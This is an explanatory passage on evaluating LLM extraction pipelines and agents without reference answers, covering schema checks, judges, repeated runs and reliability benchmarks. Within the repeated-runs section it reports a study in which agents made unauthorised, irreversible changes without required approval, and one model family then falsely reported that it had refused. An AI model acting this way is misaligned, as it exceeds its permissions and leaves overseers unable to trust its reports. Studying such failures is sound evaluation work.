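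Part of that rise probably comes from outputs that used to fail outright and so had no values to count. That can't explain all of it, because some models also produced fewer perfect outputs. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 433 perfect outputs to 364. This model normally reasons before it answers, and enforcing a schema from the first token may have prevented that. If so, Nguyen and colleagues' proof wouldn't apply. Whatever the cause, a team that turns on schema enforcement should expect fewer broken outputs but may get more wrong values.

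### Valid records with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the form of model outputs separately from their values. Results reported in April 2026 covered 21 models, each of which received a source text, a question and a schema. The main measure, value accuracy, was the share of values that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Source | Records | Best model | Value accuracy | Outputs that met the schema |
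|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% |
| Images | 209 | Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 99.5% |
| Audio | 115 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% |

The models received only text (Wikipedia passages, OCR text from PDF pages, and accurate meeting transcripts), so the drop comes from the kind of text and question, not from the models' image or audio processing. A real pipeline would add its own speech recognition errors.

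The scoring was strict. It marked "United States" wrong where the answer was "American" and gave no credit for correct items in the wrong order. On a softer measure, which gives partial credit for shared words, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 46.4% on the audio records. Some of the errors were therefore near misses, but others were wrong values in the correct format. In one meeting about a new product, the target age was 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35", an error no schema would reject.

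Singh and colleagues also tested schema enforcement on the audio records. It raised the share of Gemini-2.5-Flash outputs that met the schema from 86.0% to 95.6%, and value accuracy from 23.7% to 27.0%. But outputs that break the schema score zero on this benchmark, so fixing the form alone raises the score. Dividing value accuracy by the share of compliant outputs gives an accuracy among compliant outputs of about 27.6% before enforcement and 28.2% after. The same calculation gives 24.6% and 24.4% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, and 20.7% and 21.4% for GPT-5.4. Enforcement changed how many outputs met the schema but left the accuracy of their contents almost the same.

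### How retries and dropped outputs inflate compliance

A schema compliance rate depends on whether outputs are counted before or after retries. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-step question-answering pipeline. The prompt contained the schema, but nothing enforced it during decoding. When an output failed validation, the software sent the error message back to the model, up to three times per step.

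Of the 2,896 first attempts, 75.7% were valid. After retries, 99.1% of the steps had a valid output, and 948 of 973 runs finished all three steps. A team could truthfully report any of these figures. None of Claude Haiku 4.5's 475 first attempts was valid, yet 142 of its 166 runs finished. It averaged 9.36 attempts per finished run, when three would have been enough without failures.

Haiku's first attempts all failed because the model wrapped its JSON in code fences. Many pipelines strip these fences automatically, but that can hide other faults. When Verma stripped them from all 681 wrapped outputs in the main data, only 48.0% passed. Most of the others broke a length limit, a fault that did not appear in the original error message.

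Compliance rates also depend on how sensible the schema is. One rule in Verma's study required identifiers to start with a letter, so the software rejected "888_7th_avenue", a faithful rendering of the address. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 28 failures, 18 came from text slightly over a length limit, and all 18 passed when Verma checked the same outputs against higher limits. A low compliance rate may therefore reflect a problem with the schema rather than the model.

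Retries select outputs that pass the checks, even if they are wrong. An incorrect urgency category that passes on the first attempt never triggers a retry. Verma didn't measure whether the values were correct, so the 99.1% measures only compliance.

Dropping failed outputs inflates the compliance rate further. Suppose 1,000 letters come in, 800 records pass on the first attempt, 150 pass after retries and 50 never pass. Compliance is 80% on the first attempt and 95% after retries, but if the software saves only the records that pass, a later check of the database will show 100%. The missing 50 probably aren't typical, since a long letter about a patient with many illnesses is more likely to exceed a limit. The useful figures are the first-attempt rate, the final rate and the number dropped, all measured against the number of letters received.

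### An empty field is not the same as "nothing found"

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned operators' shift logs into summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. The first version gave the model the whole log and the schema and asked for the complete summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. Some sections lacked their subfields, and others held empty lists. The next crew would have seen no events or pending tasks, even after an eventful shift.

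Microsoft calls this 0% schema compliance. Its standard requires sections to have content, so it includes the third check in the table as well as the second. To find the cause, the team went through the schema field by field and asked whether each value already existed in the log. More than half did, including the timestamps, the severity levels and the operators' own descriptions. The team then rebuilt the pipeline in four steps:

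1. Ordinary code copies those values straight from the log.
2. The model decides which section each log entry belongs in and fills the fields that need interpretation. It labels every answer with the entry's ID.
3. Code merges the two. If the model has returned a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the original and records the discrepancy.
4. The model links each conclusion in the summary to the entries that support it.

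On 15 synthetic shift logs, this raised compliance to 47%. The team compared the failures with their source logs and found that in every failing case the operator had recorded no system conditions. This caused three faults. The merging code left some sections empty because it needed at least one source entry before it would write that there was nothing to report. When the operator had logged nothing, the model had nothing to sort. When the model found no follow-up tasks, it returned an empty list.

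The team changed the software so that in each of these cases it writes an entry stating what it examined and that it found nothing. Compliance rose to 73% and then to 100%, and remained at 100% when the team switched to another model.

An empty list of follow-up tasks could mean that there were none, that the step never ran, or that the software lost them. An entry such as "reviewed four conditions and the handover note, found no follow-up tasks" shows that the step ran and what it covered. If the log contains six conditions, a reader can see that two were not reviewed. For a referral, "the letter lists no allergies" is safer than a blank, because a doctor might take a blank to mean that the patient has no allergies when the software had skipped that part of the letter.

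Such an entry can still be false. If the model overlooks a task in the handover note, the software will record that it found none, and the summary will count as compliant. The 100% means that every required section had content. Microsoft's tests also confirmed that the copied fields matched the log, but the team didn't validate the model's own judgments or use real shift logs.

### Checking a record against itself and against known rules

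Some checks compare fields within one record. In Verma's pipeline, the stated number of facts had to match the number listed, and a confidence of 0.9 had to come with the label "high". Verma notes that JSON Schema can't express such rules, so software has to apply them after the model has finished. These checks found no violations, but outputs that had already failed another check skipped them, so the real violation rate could be higher.

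Other checks use rules that the organisation already has, such as maximum doses or a list of clinics. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, shows both their value and their limits with OrderBench, a test of restaurant orders. Each of its 300 cases is a customer's request, and the model has to accept it, ask a question or reject it as unsafe. Li ran four open models in May 2026, each with and without schema enforcement, for a total of 2,400 calls. With enforcement, the results were:

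| Model | Met the schema | Order exactly right | Accepted an order it should have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B-fast | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Without enforcement, GPT-OSS also met the schema every time and got 83.0% exactly right, a difference that could be due to chance. For Llama, enforcement raised compliance from 68.7% to 100% and cut unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%. Li left out a fifth model that often ran out of space and failed to parse, so the perfect compliance in the table partly reflects which models Li included. "Exactly right" is a strict standard, since leaving out a default size counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS's errors were comparatively harmless. In 600 calls, it accepted only one order that it should have stopped.

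Software can catch some of these errors without knowing the right order. Qwen accepted a burger with pineapple, and comparing the order with the menu would show that the restaurant doesn't offer pineapple. Gemma accepted satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Software could catch that by comparing the allergy with the ingredients, but only if the model had recorded the allergy. If the model drops it, the remaining fields are consistent and the order goes through. Similarly, a check on drug doses can't account for a kidney disease that the model left out of the record.

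Another customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and Qwen put avocado in both. The resulting order breaks no rule, and many customers might want it, so a check can catch the mistake only by comparing the order with what this customer said.

### Tracing values to the source

A traceability check makes that comparison. In a simple version, the model has to quote a passage for each value, and software searches the letter for that passage. This works well for catching invented details. Searching the meeting transcript for "25 to 35" would have exposed the false age range.

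But a text search ignores context. The words "swollen joints" also occur in "no swollen joints" and in a sentence about the patient's mother. Models can also copy a value correctly but attach it to the wrong thing. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) tested models on converting long lists of records into a new JSON structure. Gemma 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% of them in the right place. A check that only searches the source for each value would have passed almost all of them. A referral with the same kind of error might list one drug with another drug's dose.

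The smaller models misplaced more values as the number of records grew. With 16 records, they correctly placed nearly every value they kept. With 32, they still kept over 91% of the values but correctly placed only 74% to 83% of them. Two larger models, Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B, had little trouble even with 96 records. Microsoft's design avoids much of this risk because code copies each entry's values together, and the model refers to the entry only by its ID.

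Traceability checks also depend on an accurate source text. If the OCR software reads "5 mg" as "50 mg", the model will copy the wrong dose, and the check will pass because "50 mg" appears in the text. This is a shared error, meaning that several models or checks make the same mistake on the same input. Some fields, such as the urgency category, can't be traced because the letter doesn't state them.

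### Comparing the output with an independent signal

An LLM's answer can sometimes be checked against a related measurement from another instrument or model. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026) did this with diagnoses of simulated NASA jet engines. A small neural network used sensor readings to compute an anomaly score at each moment, which measured how far the engine had departed from normal behaviour. When the estimated risk was high enough, the system prompted an LLM to diagnose the problem and its severity.

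Wang scored 1,600 diagnoses from 32 configurations. A diagnosis earned 0.25 points for each of four things: citing at least two numbers, listing key indicators, giving a usable confidence value, and stating a severity that fitted the anomaly score. Wang counts a score of 0.75 or more as good, and 92.9% of the diagnoses reached it.

Comparing the LLM's severity ratings with the anomaly scores revealed 20 diagnoses that Wang calls safety-critical. In these, the LLM rated the problem as low or medium even though the score was above 2.0, which Wang treats as elevated. A format check would have accepted these diagnoses, but someone relying on one might leave a failing part in service.

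The study's 100% parse rate may not cover all 1,600 diagnoses. Wang reports it for a comparison of two models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, on one of the four engine datasets and with one rule for calling the LLM. Wang repeats the figure in general terms in an appendix but doesn't break it down by configuration.

The number of understatements is also uncertain. Wang reports 99 severity mismatches among the 113 diagnoses that scored below 0.75, but defines them in almost the same words as the 20 safety-critical cases and doesn't explain the difference. Some understatements may also be missing from these counts, because a diagnosis that understates the severity but meets the other three criteria scores 0.75 and counts as good. Averaging several checks can hide a failure of the most important one, just as averaging over patients can.

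A disagreement also doesn't show which side is wrong. The anomaly score also comes from a model, and Wang's scoring didn't compare the diagnoses with the engines' true remaining life, which the simulated data include. Both models depend on the same sensors, so a faulty sensor could make both wrong. Still, sending 20 conflicts to an engineer takes much less work than reviewing 1,600 diagnoses. A hospital could do something similar by having a specialist review every referral marked "Routine" for a patient whose recent blood tests show severe inflammation.

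### What is missing from the output

Omissions are the largest gap in these checks. Tracing starts from a value in the output, so it can't find a fact that was left out. A required-field check catches only a completely empty field, so a list with three of four drugs passes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three human audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

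Software can look for omissions by checking whether each item in the source appears in the output. This is easy when the source consists of numbered entries, as in a shift log, because code can check that every ID appears in the summary. The facts in a letter aren't numbered, so a person or a program has to list them first. Software with a drug dictionary can find the drug names in a letter and check that each one is in the record, but it won't find a symptom that the doctor described in unusual words.

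Fox and colleagues used models to list the facts in a consultation and then look for each one in the note. LLM judges that just looked for problems did little better than chance at detecting omissions. Two versions of the fact-by-fact method did better, but still missed most incomplete notes. One flagged only 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones, while the other flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Passing this kind of check is therefore weak evidence that a note is complete.

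Some facts never reach the model. *HUGO-CS* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts experiments on cold spray, a method of coating surfaces with metal powder, from scientific papers. On 20 hand-labelled papers, 89.6% of the experiments it extracted were correct, but it found only 86.3% of the experiments in the papers. Many of those it missed had results that appeared only in figures, and the pipeline read only text. Listing every fact in that text wouldn't have revealed them, so a search for missing facts has to start from the original document. For a scanned referral letter, comparing the number of pages received with the number converted to text could show that part of it is missing.

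## What do repeated runs and reworded inputs show?

The checks in the last section examine one output at a time. A team can also run the pipeline again, on the same letter or on a version changed in a known way, and compare the outputs with each other, which often requires no reference answers.

### The same letter, several times

If a pipeline processes one referral letter five times and returns Urgent three times and Semi-Urgent twice, at least two of the five runs are wrong, assuming only one category is right. Adding up these errors over many letters gives a minimum error rate. For example, if 80 of 100 letters get the same category in all five runs, 12 split four to one and 8 split three to two, at least 12 + 16 = 28 of the 500 runs are wrong, or 5.6%. The true rate could be much higher, because the 80 unanimous letters could all be wrong. It could also be lower if some letters have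 two acceptable categories, as 8 of Roberts's 20 did.

Repeated runs also reveal failures that a single test would probably miss. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models tasks in simulated customer-service and IT databases. After each run, software compared the database with its starting state to find irreversible changes the task didn't authorise. In 2,128 runs, no model caused damage every time it attempted a given task.

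In one task, a change to an IT system needed an advisory board's approval, so the model should have stopped and waited. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test would look safe 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure (0.84¹⁸ is about 4%). During development, Khurdi found 13 pairs of model and task that produced damage, and a single run missed the problem 80% of the time on average. For five pairs involving models held back for a final test, the figure was 57.5%, but Khurdi considers five too few to confirm the earlier result.

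These tests needed some reference information, since someone had to specify what counted as damage in each task. One model family made the unauthorised change and then reported that it had refused, so a tester should compare the records a pipeline saves as well as the messages it writes.

### Changing the input in a known way

Software engineers call the difficulty of knowing the right output the oracle problem. *Metamorphic testing*, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, partly avoids this problem. The tester states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). For example, a number and its negative should have the same square, which a tester can check without knowing what the square is.

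Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule, called a metamorphic relation, as

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

Here *x*₁ is the original input, *x*₂ is the changed one and *f* is the system under test. If the inputs have the relationship *R*ᵢ, the outputs should have the relationship *R*ₒ. For the referral pipeline, two useful relations are:

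- **Same urgency:** moving the list of current drugs from the end of the letter to the start shouldn't change the urgency category.
- **Higher urgency:** adding sudden loss of vision to a letter about a suspected artery inflammation should make the category more urgent, unless it is already Emergency.

A pipeline that marks every patient as Routine passes the same-urgency test but fails the higher-urgency one. A pipeline that places most patients one category too low could pass both. Metamorphic tests can therefore show that something is wrong, but passing them doesn't show that the categories are right.

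Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" for the original wording and "entailment" for a paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong. The models' answers broke the relation in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for some relations.

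Cho and colleagues read 937 of these violations and found that only about 60% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, which can happen when a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning or when two differently worded answers are both acceptable. If the same share of violations were real across all the tests, about one test in nine would have exposed a real fault. Comparing outputs with human labels found more faults overall, but the metamorphic tests caught some that the labels missed (11%, by Cho and colleagues' count).

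False alarms should be rarer for the urgency category, because software can compare two categories exactly. But the reworded letters still need checking. Rewriting "no longer has swollen joints" as "has swollen joints" would change the condition described, so the urgency might rightly change too.

Random variation can also look like sensitivity to wording. If the category changes in 4% of pairs with identical letters and 10% of pairs with reworded letters, the rewording accounts for only about 6 percentage points. A tester therefore needs to run the original letter repeatedly for comparison. Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations and rerunning them whenever the model or prompt changes. A rise in the failure rate is then a reason to investigate, even if every run includes some false alarms.

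### Fifteen agents on two benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) combined repeated runs with several kinds of changed conditions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two benchmarks. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require skills such as web browsing and reading files. They also used 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from Tau-bench, such as changing a booking, after leaving out 24 with known faults.

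Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agents' tools fail. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and the team set it to zero where they could. Outputs still varied, partly because of small differences in how the servers carry out calculations, so setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that the same letter will get the same result.

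The study's twelve metrics cover four dimensions of reliability. The last column shows whether each one needs reference answers, based on the paper and Princeton's *Methodology*:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Needs reference answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | Yes, except for yes/no outputs |
| Consistency | Types of action | Whether successful runs use similar actions | Yes, to identify successful runs |
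| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether successful runs take actions in a similar order | Yes, to identify successful runs |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and other resource use vary | No |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of normal accuracy kept when tools fail | Yes |
| Robustness | Environment | Share kept when field names and formats change | Yes |
| Robustness | Prompt | Share kept when the instructions are reworded | Yes |
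| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | Yes |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | Yes |
| Predictability | Brier score | Average squared gap between confidence and result, subtracted from 1 | Yes |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules | No, but it needs rules and a judge |
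| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur | No, but it needs rules and a judge |

The paper's appendix limits the comparison of resource use to successful runs, which would require reference answers to identify, but the methodology page includes all runs. For the safety metrics, GPT-4o judged whether the agents had broken written rules, and its judgments could be wrong.

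### How outcome consistency works

If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The overall score is the average over all *T* tasks:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p* − 1)²

With five runs, the calculation gives:

| Successful runs | *p* | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | (2 − 1)² = 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 0 of 5 | 0 | (0 − 1)² = 1 |

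An agent that fails a task on every run therefore gets a perfect consistency score for that task. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent got 12.9% of answers right but tied for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84. A software fault can also cause consistent failure. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results site, reports that a missing import made agents fail every task involving an .xlsx spreadsheet until the team fixed it.

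For yes/no outputs, the formula works without an answer key. If an agent answers "yes" in four of five runs, its success rate is 0.8 if "yes" is right and 0.2 if "no" is right. Both rates give a consistency of 0.36, because (2 × 0.8 − 1)² and (2 × 0.2 − 1)² are equal.

This doesn't carry over to the five urgency categories. If the right answer is Emergency, a pipeline could return Routine, Urgent and Semi-Urgent in different runs and still score 1, because all three are wrong. For categories, counting how often pairs of runs agree makes more sense, and it also needs no answer key.

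The score is also biased upwards when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each task would have a long-run consistency of 0, but five runs per task would give about 0.2 on average, because the agent would succeed or fail every time on some tasks by luck.

An earlier version of the study used a formula that gave a task a consistency score of zero unless all five runs had the same outcome, so a task with four successes out of five scored zero. After readers pointed out the mistake, the team adopted the current formula, which gives that task 0.36.

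A related measure, *pass^k*, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If each independent run has a 90% chance of success, pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An agent that always fails gets zero, but calculating pass^k requires knowing which runs succeeded. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) builds on this measure and also tests agents with changed tasks and failing tools.

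### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat a success and tended to take similar actions in a different order.

Rewording the instructions made some agents much less accurate. An automated system rewrote them with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One agent that normally answered 68.5% of GAIA questions correctly kept only 77% of that accuracy, while another that normally answered 73.3% correctly kept 96%. On tau-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy.

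This measure can miss changes in individual answers. If rewording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same and the agent gets a perfect score. A metamorphic test would flag all twenty changes. Rewording may also change a task's difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, but a reworded version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant.

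Most agents did well when the team changed data formats or made tools fail. But the tool-failure results are weak evidence of how agents would cope with a tool that often stays broken, because agents would rarely see an error. The test triggered a fault on 20% of calls, and the paper's pseudocode then retries up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would see an error only if all three retries failed, which would happen on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls.

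Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but not always at telling which answers were wrong, an ability that had stagnated or worsened on GAIA. On tau-bench, accepting only an agent's most confident results was usually no better than picking at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. A hospital that wants to use confidence to decide which letters a nurse reviews would need to test this on its own letters.

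Safety, which the overall reliability score leaves out, improved more clearly. On the 26 tau-bench tasks, GPT-4o found at least one rule violation in 64% of the tasks on Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, compared with about 6% on its *GPT-5.5* page. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations.

The results show how the metrics behave, but not how reliable the latest models are, because developers have released newer models since the study. In late November 2026, the tracker still listed 15 agents, and the team wrote in its update that it had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8.

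### What faulty answer keys changed

Some of the 24 tau-bench tasks that the team left out had answer keys that contained the wrong passenger details or required an agent to cancel a flight against the airline's policy. Others were ambiguous or asked for bookings on dates that had already passed.

The effect is visible in earlier results for 13 agents, which appear on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks and Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 clean ones. Averaging over the agents gives:

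| | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Rule compliance | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Accuracy rose by 18 points, while consistency and robustness hardly changed. A wrong answer key can mark the same correct action as a failure in every run, which lowers accuracy but not consistency. It can also make an agent look overconfident when its confidence was justified, which would explain some of the improvement in calibration. The clean tasks may also be easier in other ways, so wrong keys may not explain the whole difference. The consistency figures predate the corrected formula, but the old formula also gave a perfect score to tasks the agent failed every time.

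Removing the faulty tasks affected some agents more than others. Princeton's *Agent* page for OpenAI's o1 shows accuracy rising from 49.6% to 72.3%. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the benchmark's maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026.

### Does better accuracy make these tests unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the earlier objection that high enough accuracy makes separate reliability measures unnecessary. An agent that is always right is always consistent, but current agents are far from that. Two agents can also have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same tasks, which developers can identify and guard against, while the other fails on different tasks each run.

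The tracker's results partly support the objection. The four agents with the highest average accuracy also have the four highest overall reliability scores. Part of this connection comes from the formulas. If average accuracy is *a*, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². This minimum rises from 0.36 at 80% accuracy to 0.96 at 99%, where consistency can vary very little.

But reliability and accuracy are only loosely connected. On GAIA, one agent with 25.7% accuracy has an overall reliability score of 0.82. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a score of 0.79, though its accuracy is 62.8%. Reliability scores are useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy, but choosing by reliability alone could favour an agent that is usually wrong.

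Rabanser and colleagues argue that predictable failures are easier to manage, but that is true only after someone has found them. Without reference answers, predictable failures can be harder to find than random ones. For example, two pipelines might each sort 1,000 letters into "urgent" or "not urgent" with 90% accuracy. Pipeline C always gets the same 100 letters wrong, while Pipeline D has an independent 10% chance of error each time it processes any letter.

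If the hospital runs every letter three times and sends any with differing answers to a nurse, the nurse will see about 270 letters with D. The other 730 will get the same answer all three times, and only about one of those answers will be wrong. C always gives the same answer to the same letter, so the nurse will see none of its letters and all 100 errors will remain.

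## Can other models stand in for the missing answers?

Running Pipeline C again won't expose its 100 errors, but a different model might get some of those letters right. To find such errors, teams ask an LLM judge (a language model that rates another model's output) whether each record is acceptable, or they give several models the same task and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

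### A judge's two kinds of error

Without a reference answer, a judge needs something else to grade against. It can use the source, reading the letter beside the triage record and looking for statements in the record that the letter doesn't support. It can also use a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "the record lists every current drug".

A judge can reject a correct record or accept a wrong one. Its sensitivity is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect outputs it rejects. Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 records, 900 of them correct, and a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%:

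| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 correct records | 855 | 45 |
| 100 wrong records | 40 | 60 |

The judge accepts 89.5% of the records, which is close to the true 90% only because its 45 false rejections nearly cancel its 40 false acceptances. If the pipeline got worse and only 700 of the 1,000 records were correct, the same judge would accept 78.5% of them, 8.5 points above the true rate. A judge that accepted 90% of records at random would also look accurate on the first batch. The acceptance rate is a poor guide to the pipeline's accuracy until someone has measured both of the judge's error rates, usually on a small human-labelled sample.

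Those rates vary a lot between models. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models decide whether a response agreed with a reference answer, which is easier than judging without one. With one of their prompts, the smallest model accepted 78.6% of the wrong responses and rejected about 12% of the right ones. These two error rates add up to about 91 percentage points, while guessing would give 100. For the four best judges, the total was between 9 and 13 points.

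### When the rubric misses the harm

A judge can apply its rubric much as a doctor would and still overlook something important. *IatroBench* (2026) tested six models on 60 physician-written medical scenarios in which caution and helpfulness conflict. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each response for harm caused by what it said and, from 0 to 4, for harm caused by what it left out. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a stricter procedure for some of the responses, checking each against the physician's list of critical actions before scoring it.

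Opus and the judge scored the same 767 responses. Opus found some omission harm in 551 of them, and the judge gave 477 of those (86.6%) a score of zero.

In one scenario, a patient takes a benzodiazepine, a sedative that can be deadly to stop too quickly. The patient's psychiatrist has retired and the GP won't prescribe the drug. Opus gave a schedule for reducing the dose when a psychiatrist asked, but when the patient asked, it recommended seeking medical help and gave no schedule. The judge found no omission harm in any of the ten responses. The stricter procedure gave an average omission harm score of 2.0 to the responses to the patient and 0.2 to those to the psychiatrist.

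*IatroBench* attributes much of the problem to one question in the judge's rubric. A response that offers "at least one concrete, actionable path forward" can't get an omission score above 1, and telling someone to go to an emergency department usually counts as such a path. Two physicians graded 100 responses with the same rubric, and one of them agreed with the judge about as well as with the other physician. A team that validated the judge in the usual way, by comparing it with human graders, would have concluded that it worked.

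The stricter scores also came from an LLM, so 86.6% can't be taken as the share of harmful omissions that the judge missed. The researchers planned to check those scores against physicians' scores but didn't. Only seven responses had scores from every grader, and on those the physicians averaged 0.14 and 0.00, the judge 0.29 and Opus 1.43. Opus may have been too harsh. It is also unsettled whether giving the patient a schedule would be the right response. I think the safest conclusion is that agreement with human graders tests whether a judge applies a rubric as they do, not whether the rubric covers the harm.

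Judges also gave different scores with the same rubric. On average, Opus scored omission harm 0.50 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.2 scored it 0.31 higher. Gemini 3 Pro's average was within 0.01 of Flash's. The two Google models may agree only because they are lenient about the same things, so using one to confirm the other could give a team false reassurance.

The choice of judge even changed which model seemed to withhold information from patients. Opus's responses to patients scored 0.65 points worse than its responses to doctors when Opus was the judge, but only 0.06 worse when Gemini 3 Flash was. Llama 4's gap was 0.38 with Opus as judge and 0.83 with Gemini. The judges scored partly different sets of responses, but their results differ enough that I wouldn't rank the models on this measure using either judge alone.

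### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If no single judge is reliable enough, a team can compare several. The simplest method is a majority vote, but this gives a weak model as much influence as a strong one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate how reliable each rater is from the ratings alone. For the referral letters, it works like this:

1. Treat the right category for each letter as a hidden label.
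2. Give each model a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each answer. Each entry is the probability that the model gives that answer when that label is true.
3. Guess the labels, for instance by majority vote.
4. Use the guessed labels to fill in each model's matrix and to estimate how common each label is.
5. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label for each letter.
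6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 5, the probability that a letter's true label is *t* is proportional to

π(*t*) × *M*₁(*t*, *y*₁) × *M*₂(*t*, *y*₂) × *M*₃(*t*, *y*₃)

where π(*t*) is the share of letters with that label, *y*₁ to *y*₃ are the three models' answers, and each *M* is the matching entry in a model's matrix.

Suppose models A, B and C sort 1,000 letters into "urgent" and "not urgent". Half of the letters are urgent, and each model is equally accurate on both kinds, so a single accuracy can replace each model's matrix. All three models agree on 450 letters. A disagrees with the other two on 130, B does on 210, and C does on the remaining 210.

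If the majority is always right, A is right on 87% of the letters and B and C on 79% each. We can then ask how likely A is to be right when the other two disagree with it. The odds are (0.87/0.13) × (0.21/0.79)², or about 0.47 to 1, which is a probability of 32%. Majority voting had treated this as zero. Counting those letters as 32% right for A and 68% right for B and C, and doing the same for the other patterns, gives new accuracies, and the cycle repeats:

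| | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance that A is right against both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 87.0% | 79.0% | 32% |
| After one round | 85.2% | 74.4% | 41% |
| After two rounds | 85.2% | 72.8% | 45% |
| When the numbers settle | 90.0% | 70.0% | 62% |

By the end, the method overrules the majority whenever A disagrees with both other models. I built the example from models that really are 90%, 70% and 70% accurate, so this is the right choice. It gets 900 letters right, compared with 868 for majority voting.

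The information comes from how often each pair of models agrees. If two models have accuracies *a* and *b* and their errors are independent, then

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

A agrees with B on 66% of the letters and with C on 66%, while B and C agree on 58%. The left side is therefore 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16 for the three pairs. Combining the equations gives (2*a* − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64 for A, so A is either 90% accurate or 10% accurate, with B and C at 30% in the second case. Both solutions fit because swapping every label leaves the agreement rates the same, so the method has to assume that the models are better than chance.

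The method also needs a lot of data. With the clinic's five urgency categories, each model's matrix has 25 entries. If only 10 of 200 letters are emergencies, the method can estimate how a model handles emergencies only from those 10. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, points out this problem for test sets of a few hundred items and proposes a related method that needs fewer parameters because it treats ratings as points on an ordered scale. Ahn's method still assumes that the judges' ratings are independent given an item's true quality.

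### What happens when models make the same mistakes

The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose B and C are now two copies of one model that always give the same answer and are still 70% accurate, while A is still 90% accurate and its errors are independent of theirs. All three agree on 660 letters, and A is outvoted on the other 340. The Dawid–Skene method gives accuracy estimates of 100% for B and C and 66% for A. In fact, A is right on 270 of the 340 letters where it disagrees with B and C.

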